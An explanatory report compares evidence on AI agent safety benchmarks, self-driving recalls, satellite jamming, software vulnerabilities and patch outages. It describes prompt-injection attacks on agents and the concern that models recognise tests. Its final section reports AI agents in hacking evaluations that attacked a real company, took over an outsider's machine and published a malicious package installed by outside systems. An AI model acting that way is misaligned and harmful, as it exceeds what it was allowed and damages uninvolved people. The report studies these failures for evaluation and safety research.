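Gohar and colleagues sorted defeaters into seven broad categories. One covers errors of logic, such as concluding that a battery will last eight minutes because it lasted through two one-minute flights. Another covers the setting, such as interference that stops the drone from sending its battery level to the ground. A storm or a jammer could cause that interference, so a single defeater can cover both an accident and an attack. A third covers bad evidence, such as a machine-learning model whose training data left out the winds around tall buildings.

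The list comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers, because companies publish few assurance cases. It can prompt an engineer to look for weaknesses, but a case that passes every item may still have a defeater that nobody imagined. Analysts also tend to seek support for what they already believe, which is why Rushby and others recommend a systematic search.

AI companies have begun to write arguments in this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and part of the evidence for this is behavioural tests of the models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. In an assurance case, that possibility would be a defeater, and more tests of the same kind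 wouldn't remove it, because the model might recognise those too.

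## Whether models that score well on one property score well on the others

If safety, security and reliability failures had one strong common cause, a model that did well on tests of one property would usually do well on tests of the others. Anyone with an account can check this by testing dozens of models and comparing the results, whereas an auditor needs a company's permission to look inside a model. So far, models mostly rank differently on tests of different properties. This is evidence against a single dominant cause, but it is weak evidence because models often rank differently even on tests of the same property.

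### Comparing two rankings

Benchmarks use different scales, so researchers usually compare the order in which they place the models. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two tests give the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th on another. Four models move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

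With few models, chance alone can produce a large correlation. If two rankings are unrelated, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18.

General capability can also make scores on different properties correlate, since a more capable model may do better on any test with complicated instructions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites the finding in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

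A partial correlation estimates how much association would remain among equally capable models. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, and of a and b with capability, it is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.5 and a = b = 0.7, the result is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so capability accounts for almost all of the association.

Adjusting for capability can hide the shared cause that the researcher is looking for, because capability may be that cause. For example, understanding instructions better may prevent both accidents and successful attacks.

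### Four tests of agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for software agents. Two of these test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In tasks described in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, for example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while an attacker wants it to send money to another account.

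- R-Judge: the model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent: the model meets hidden instructions in 300 cases, and its score is the share of its valid responses that don't follow them.
- AgentHarm: the user requests one of 44 harmful tasks with several steps, and the score falls as the agent completes more of the task.
- AgentDojo: the agent has ordinary office work to do while an attacker tries to hijack it. Only five models have results, too few for a comparison.

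Eighteen models had results on the first three, which ranked them very differently. Here are four of them, with higher scores meaning safer:

| Model | R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second from last on InjecAgent. Its first place may be partly due to incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The model gave valid responses in only 39% of the InjecAgent cases. Its InjecAgent score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

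The formula behind a score can also reorder the models. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records in R-Judge are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated at +0.76 with F1 but only +0.16 with the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless. R-Judge therefore looks more like a test of capability when researchers use F1.

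### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between results on R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models. Early in the project, when they had results on both for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and models that avoided harmful tasks seemed to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour.

With seven models, a correlation of −0.64 is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 isn't stable either, since leaving out one developer's models changes it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

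The other two pairs of benchmarks had correlations of +0.30 (R-Judge and InjecAgent) and −0.33 (InjecAgent and AgentHarm). Wang and colleagues also looked for a common factor behind scores on five benchmarks: these three, MMLU, and GPQA (a set of very hard science questions). If the scores had a strong common cause, one weighted combination of them should account for much more of the variation than it would in random data. The best combination accounted for 41% of the variation in the ranks, and random data can reach about 44%, so Wang and colleagues retained no common factor.

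Using scores instead of ranks raised the figure to 49%, which looks more like a real factor. But AgentHarm then ran in the opposite direction from the other four measures, so the factor would not be one of general safety. Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. That median probably includes pairs with the knowledge tests, because the median of the three safety pairs alone is 0.02.

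### After adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues then compared the three benchmarks with three other tests. The first measured success on 40 customer-service tasks for a shop, the second how often a model avoided committing blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and the third how well it resisted 50 forbidden requests written as jailbreaks. The first row below shows unadjusted correlations with capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA. The other rows show correlations adjusted for capability.

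| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The only clear correlation among the adjusted figures is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, at +0.72. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so they largely overlap, even if a developer classes one as a safety test and the other as a security test. InjecAgent and the jailbreak test both involve attacks, yet their adjusted correlation is only +0.21. How closely two tests correlate seems to depend more on the behaviour they measure than on whether they are labelled safety or security.

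Even the +0.72 is uncertain. Resampling the developers gives a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. The interval would include zero if two models without AgentHarm results had scored well on AgentHarm.

The study found no other clear associations, but it was too small to rule them out. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting an adjusted correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or more. It would miss a correlation of 0.4 about two times in three, so it could easily miss a moderately important shared cause. It also ran each model only once on each test, so its measure of task success is closer to capability than to reliability.

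Wang and colleagues later added newer models to two of the comparisons, for a total of about 40 models from 12 developers. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, while its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to use dangerous tools, also found only a weak correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Adjusting for capability is sensible, but the relation between capability and safety depends on the test and the models.

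### Twelve models and a doubtful column

A comparison from May 2026 seems to point even more strongly against a common cause. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents break rules to reach a performance target. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. It would be 1 if all four tests ranked the models identically, and would average 0.25 if the rankings were unrelated.

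One of the four tests contributed almost nothing, because ten of those 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent and so tied.

The AgentDojo results look wrong. Li and colleagues report that 100% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although no InjecAgent attack succeeded against any of the three. Inspect Evals reports that only 7–9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simplest explanation is that the AgentDojo column shows the share of attacks each model resisted. Li and colleagues instead explain the high figures by saying that very capable models follow all instructions, including an attacker's. Llama 4 Maverick's figure of 92% does fit the column as printed, since that model was also by far the most vulnerable on InjecAgent.

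The result depends on whether a high score in this column is good or bad. Recalculated from the published scores with the standard correction for ties, W is about 0.19 with the column as printed and about 0.56 with it reversed. A W of 0.56 would mean fair agreement, but about half of it would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the worst of the 11 models on all four tests. Until somebody checks the column's direction, this comparison is poor evidence either way.

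In a survey that doesn't depend on these scores, the same paper by Li and colleagues sorts 40 safety benchmarks for agents by the risk they mainly test. Nine mainly test risks from several agents interacting, and seven mainly test attacks on an agent's memory or other problems with stored information. None mainly tests robustness, which here includes behaving the same way when a request is reworded and not letting one mistake spread through a plan, though seven cover it in part. Of the 40, 24 report safety without reporting usefulness, so an agent that did nothing could score well on them. Researchers who want to compare safety with reliability therefore have to get the reliability scores elsewhere.

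### Measuring reliability on its own

Rabanser and colleagues supply such scores. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: 165 research problems called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The results feed twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
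|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations |

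Outcome consistency on one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score 0.36. The first version of the paper mistakenly gave every mixed result a zero, and the final version corrects the error.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score can hide them too. An agent that causes the worst possible harm on one task in 100 would still score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

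Princeton's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores 15 agents. The five most accurate average 77% accuracy, and the five least accurate average 33%. The more accurate group scores only slightly higher on consistency (0.79 compared with 0.73) and robustness (0.95 compared with 0.90). Robustness had little room to rise because most models already cope well with failing tools and changed formats. They differ more in how they cope with reworded instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

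The dashboard's scores also allow a direct comparison between safety, in the sense of limited damage, and the parts of reliability. These rank correlations are calculated from them, with accuracy as the measure of capability:

| Pair | Correlation | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and robustness | +0.17 | −0.16 |
| Consistency and safety | +0.37 | −0.28 |
| Robustness and safety | +0.38 | −0.10 |
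| Predictability and safety | +0.93 | +0.74 |

The first three correlations are weak, and after the adjustment none differs from zero by much more than one standard deviation (0.27 for 15 agents). Among equally accurate agents, those that repeat their results reliably are no less likely to break a rule. The least accurate agent, which solved 17% of the tasks, had the fifth-best score for consistent outcomes because it failed so regularly.

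Predictability and safety are the exception. An agent that recognises when it is likely to fail might also stop before it issues a wrong refund, so the two could plausibly share a cause. But recent models have improved on both, and both correlate so closely with accuracy (+0.90 and +0.85) that the adjusted figure depends on small differences between a few agents. To test for a shared cause, somebody would need to improve one agent's estimates of its own success and check whether it then broke fewer rules.

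Rabanser and colleagues did not test attacks, so their scores can't link reliability to security.

### Reasons for a low correlation

Noisy tests weaken correlations. If each test has a reliability between 0 and 1, meaning how well two halves of it agree, the expected correlation is

observed = true × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the three main benchmarks had reliabilities of at least 0.96, so the choice of questions explains very little of their disagreement. The blackmail and leaking test had a reliability of only 0.70. If its true correlation with a test of reliability 0.96 were 0.5, the measured correlation would be about 0.41. These reliabilities don't account for variation from running a model again on another day.

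A larger problem is that tests with the same name may measure different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks of harmful responses on 13 open models and swapped their scoring methods. For one set of prompts, the share of the same responses counted as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%, depending on the method. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud (average correlation 0.84) but much less so for privacy (0.29). If two tests of privacy can agree this poorly, a correlation of 0.3 between a safety test and a security test is weak evidence that safety and security have separate causes.

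Developers' priorities can also make models rank differently on different properties. Wang and colleagues found that, among models with similar capability, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. If one company trains mainly against jailbreaks and another mainly against prompt injection, the first company's model will rank higher on jailbreak tests and the second's on prompt injection tests, even if both started with the same weakness.

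A weakness that every model has, like the fallback missing from every drone in a fleet, can't affect how the models rank. Fixed security tests may miss such a weakness, because attackers adapt. NIST, the American standards agency, describes an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, but attacks designed for the new model succeeded far more often than the earlier ones. If a shared component affects two failures in opposite directions, as some experiments on hallucination and refusal suggest, the correlation could even be negative.

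### Reasons for a high correlation

Scores on two tests may correlate because the tests share a method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that fraud scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with scores for other harms on the same benchmark, almost as high as the 0.84 between fraud scores on different benchmarks. A general tendency to refuse could produce this, but so could a scoring method that is strict about everything. Their 13 models also included three with the ability to refuse deliberately removed. Two of these scored near the bottom on every test, and such extreme cases raise all the correlations.

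Counting the same models many times can make a correlation look better supported than it is. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher general ability was associated with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). Once each model's and each language's average was removed, the correlation was −0.03. A model's relative strength in a particular language was therefore almost unrelated to how well it resisted attacks in that language.

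Leaked answers can raise several scores at once. Researchers at Princeton found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file or on public websites, and blocked these routes for the final version. An agent that looks up the answer will seem accurate and consistent, and rewording the question will have little effect on its performance.

Finally, a high score may come from safeguards outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores because the developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Such a filter can improve results on both refusal and jailbreak tests, and it is a real fix for both problems. However, it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database during a legitimate task.

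## Failure records from deployed systems

Benchmarks measure failures under conditions that researchers chose. Records from deployed systems show which conditions cause failures in practice, so they might also show whether the same conditions enable both accidents and attacks. But most of these records are company reports to regulators, which seldom contain enough detail to tell an attack from an accident.

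### Why test drivers took over

In most tests of self-driving cars, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong. California calls such a takeover a disengagement, and since 2014 it has required companies with testing permits to report them every year.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports from September 2014 to November 2016, in which twelve manufacturers recorded 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1.1 million miles. A program assigned each event a type of fault by comparing the manufacturer's description with a dictionary of phrases. It attributed about 44% of disengagements to machine-learned perception, which recognises the car's surroundings, and 20% to machine-learned planning and control. The total, 64%, is the study's best-known figure.

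That figure covers fewer events than it seems to. The study gives a usable breakdown for only four manufacturers:

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Hardware and ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% |

These add up to 1,431 disengagements, of which 921, or 64%, involved perception, planning or control. The 64% therefore appears to describe about a quarter of the 5,328 disengagements. The breakdown leaves out Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which reported almost two-thirds of all the disengagements while driving 0.4% of the miles.

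The figures in Volkswagen's row probably reflect how it reported disengagements more than how its cars performed. All of its disengagements were automatic, meaning that the car triggered the handover to the driver. A car can detect that its computer has frozen, but it can't report a pedestrian it failed to detect. At Waymo and Nissan, human drivers started about half of the disengagements, and drivers can notice what the car missed.

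The study is still reasonable evidence that perception was a major weakness in early prototypes. It can't establish what share of failures perception caused, and the cars have changed a great deal since.

### Closed lanes in 2026

Banerjee and colleagues classified undetected construction zones as perception failures. Ten years after those test drives, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, still had trouble with construction zones.

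*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lists 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The same stress condition therefore exposed weaknesses in both perception and planning.

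According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Better sensors would not have prevented this planning failure, because the car had already detected the water.

The 13 construction-zone cases happened on three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, so these cases are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 13. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, so comparing one car with another can't reveal it, as with the drone fleet that has no fallbacks.

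Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from the danger. SFist (2026) reported that in May the company took them off freeways in four metropolitan areas, a day after it suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and flooding. This made the service safer but less available.

Waymo then updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. None of these incidents involved a collision or injury, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At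 the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

These incidents show that a repair can fix the causes an investigation found and still leave others that produce the same failure. The June update may have prevented many other incidents, but Waymo hasn't published how many construction zones its cars passed correctly before and after it.

The behavior of Waymo's cars around school buses may be another example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update for cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

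### Would an attack show up?

Nothing in Waymo's filings suggests that anyone attacked the cars. But what would a successful attack look like in records like these?

Banerjee and colleagues had no category for attacks. If somebody had tampered with a camera image, their program would probably have attributed the failure to the recognition system. A jammed satellite receiver would fit their category for a sensor that "failed to localize in time", and a flood of hostile messages would fit their category for a network that receives data too fast. Jha and colleagues simulated an attack on Apollo that hid pedestrians for no longer than the detector's natural lapses. Even an engineer with the full camera log might have mistaken it for an ordinary lapse. So the lack of attacks in the disengagement reports is almost no evidence that attacks were rare.

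California has since replaced these reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces new requirements to report system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck. Under the old rules, each company decided what counted as a technology failure, but some of the new measures leave less to a company's judgement. For example, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) proposed to define hard braking as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with further conditions on the speed lost and the type of road.

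But the new categories describe what the car did, which can be the same whether the cause was an attack or a fault. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A count of immobilisations could put that taxi in the same category as one whose computer had crashed.

A full investigation can reveal much more. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports about the crash. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed whether it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. After each change, the software that predicted where she would go could no longer use her earlier path.

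The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed any emergency action for one second in case it was a false alarm. At 39 miles per hour, it travelled about 17 metres in that second. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get out of the way. Uber had added the delay to reduce sudden stops, which would have made the car a more reliable means of transport, but this conflicted with safety.

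The crash was an accident, but an attacker might exploit the same design by making the car keep reclassifying an obstacle. An engineer can see that possibility only because the investigators described how the software worked. A one-line disengagement report such as "the AV didn't see the lead vehicle" doesn't include that information.

### Counts without miles

Even a complete list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without a measure of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the federal crash reports leave out the miles driven and that several reports may describe the same crash.

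California's disengagement reports did include miles, but only for tests on the state's public roads. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used them to criticise Nuro, which had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646. The software may have become worse, or Nuro may have started testing on harder routes while it prepared a taxi service with Uber. Either explanation fits the totals, and the California DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

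When researchers have to take incident counts and mileage from separate sources, the two may not cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, slightly below the human drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the miles are all from California, while the incidents come from many places and include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. The paper warns against taking the comparison too literally.

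Companies can calculate crash rates because they know how far their own cars have driven. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider studies based on such data stronger than raw counts, but note that the company supplying the data has an interest in the result. Even a perfectly accurate crash rate would not measure how many of the crashes had a cause that an attacker could also use.

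### Satellite positioning

Satellite positioning provides the clearest field evidence that natural events and attacks can cause the same dependency to fail. Its signals reach the ground through the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere.

A solar storm disturbs the ionosphere, which delays satellite navigation signals and makes the calculated position wrong. During the storms of October 2003, a satellite-based aircraft landing system exceeded its 50-metre limit for vertical error for 15 hours on one day and 11 hours on the next, according to NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency. The next storm in NOAA's highest class, in May 2024, disrupted tractor guidance systems across the American Midwest in the middle of the planting season, and some farmers had to stop work.

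The Sun can also disrupt satellite positioning as a jammer does, by emitting radio noise at the frequencies the satellites use. On 6 December 2006, a burst of this noise made receivers on the sunlit side of the Earth lose track of satellites.

People deliberately cause both kinds of failure, using spoofing to give a receiver a wrong position and jamming to block its signal. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference with aircraft navigation in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025. The airline association IATA found that aircraft lost the GPS signal 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021. The US Maritime Administration issued a warning in June 2017 after a receiver on a ship in the Black Sea showed the ship at an airport.

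Satellite positioning can also fail without a storm or an attacker, because of faults in the operator's own equipment. In July 2019, a malfunction at the ground control centres stopped Europe's Galileo satellites from providing usable positioning for about six days. A drone that relied on Galileo alone would have lost its position.

The shared dependency doesn't imply a shared repair. The ionosphere delays a signal by roughly

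delay in metres = 40.3 × N / f²

where f is the signal's frequency in hertz and N is the number of electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path. If N is 10¹⁸, which is high but not unusual on an active day, the delay is about 16 metres at 1,575 MHz and 29 metres at 1,176 MHz, two frequencies that GPS satellites use. A receiver that listens to both can work out N from the 13-metre difference and remove most of the error. That is an excellent repair for the effect of a storm on accuracy, but a jammer can drown both frequencies and a capable spoofer can imitate both.

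Digital signatures on the signals, by contrast, help against many kinds of spoofing but not against storms. As in the formal models, the repair that works in all these cases is a way to navigate without satellites, for example with motion sensors, cameras or ground-based radio beacons.

The records also suggest that the threats differ greatly in frequency. More than 20 years passed between the two storms in NOAA's highest class, whereas pilots near war zones now encounter jamming every day. The exact increase in jamming is uncertain because many of the figures count reports. A single jammer can affect dozens of flights, and pilots who have heard about jamming are more likely to recognise and report it. A thirteenfold rise in Swedish reports therefore needn't mean thirteen times as much jamming, though better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

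Some of the jamming is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. In 2012, Federal Communications Commission investigators traced interference with a satellite landing system at Newark airport to a pickup truck. Its driver had bought a jammer to stop his employer from tracking him, and the commission later fined him almost $32,000. He jammed the signal on purpose, but he had no interest in the airport. A database that offers only "accident" and "attack" would misdescribe this event either way, and any later comparison of the two categories would depend on how the people filling in the form had chosen to classify such cases.

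### Do files with more bugs have more vulnerabilities?

The missing length check in the drone's software could lead to either a crash or a break-in. If most vulnerabilities were like this one, the parts of a program with many ordinary bugs should also have many vulnerabilities. The best-known tests of this idea are more than ten years old and concern web browsers, not autonomous systems.

Shin and Williams (2013), in *Can Traditional Fault Prediction Models Be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, studied Firefox, where 21% of the source files had known faults and 3% had known vulnerabilities. They trained one statistical model to predict which files had faults and another to predict which had vulnerabilities. Both used each file's complexity, its past faults and how much developers had changed it.

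The two models were almost equally good at finding vulnerable files. Each could find 83% of them, and 11% of the files the fault model flagged were vulnerable, compared with 12% for the specialised model. An engineer using the fault model would have to inspect about 23% of all files (0.83 × 0.03 / 0.11) to find 83% of the vulnerable ones. This is nearly four times as efficient as choosing files at random, but most of the inspected files would still have no known vulnerability.

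*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Files with more bugs before a release tended to have more vulnerabilities after it, but the association was weak. A file's size was generally a better predictor of vulnerabilities than its number of ordinary bugs. The files with the most bugs per line and those with the most vulnerabilities per line did not overlap.

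The two results can be reconciled. A long, complicated file that developers change every week is more likely to contain mistakes of every kind, so a model based on complexity and change will find both bugs and vulnerabilities. Dividing by the number of lines removes much of this effect, and in Chromium little overlap remained at the top of the two lists. Complexity and frequent change may therefore be the shared cause. Simpler code could reduce both problems, but fixing a file's ordinary bugs would be less likely to remove its vulnerabilities.

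Reporting bias also affects these records. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities where they expect attackers to look, such as in code that reads web pages, while users report whatever annoys them. The two groups' reports would differ somewhat even if the underlying mistakes had the same distribution.

Researchers have made similar collections for autonomous systems. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) examined 569 bugs in the drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot and described eight types specific to drones, such as errors in limits, parameters and initial values. Neither study compares where ordinary bugs occur with where vulnerabilities occur, so the browser results still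 need to be tested on cars or drones.

### When a security patch causes an outage

Repairing a vulnerability can make a system less reliable. In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the official explanations. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack.

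Officials attributed one failure to urgent security work. On 17 November, an internal network for classified information failed at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. The NSA described this as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organisations had been patching vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems, including at the NSA, did not come back up afterwards.

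*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who confirmed Clayton's account. AI had helped to find the recent vulnerabilities in PHP, but Matishak reports that it was not known whether AI had found the one behind this outage. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network seemed to be working again by 20 November.

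If Clayton is right, this was a case of antagonism, because a measure to keep attackers out also locked out employees. The NSA could have tested the patch for longer, but that would have left the vulnerability open in the meantime. Waiting is riskier once a patch is public, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Google reported in November that some attackers were using language models to do this.

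A single outage doesn't show how often patches cause such failures, because nobody counts the patches that work. The outage also involved an ordinary computer network, but companies update autonomous systems in the same way, and often faster. In June, Waymo installed its construction-zone software in all its driverless cars within two weeks, so a serious mistake could have affected the whole fleet.

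In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike found that the software had tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 without checking the list's length.

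## Investigations of AI agents that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that software agents had attacked real companies or people during tests of their hacking ability. The investigations went much deeper than a disengagement report or a recall notice because investigators had transcripts of what each model wrote and did, and could restart the same model partway through a run with one detail changed. Even so, Anthropic, the developer that published the most about its incidents, revised its diagnosis within weeks.

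### Four incidents and one misconfiguration

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the aim was to measure the models' capabilities.

The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test environments were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built them. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

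After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. According to Anthropic, this wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

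| Model | State of the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outsider's machine | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
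| Claude Mythos 5 | The model had found a possible route to the flag | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target had shut down automatically | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Irregular built all four exercises, so the incidents are closer to one failure of test setup than to four. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. If so, the exercise pointed the model towards PyPI, and the harm occurred because the library was real.

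### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they could arguably have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also said that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

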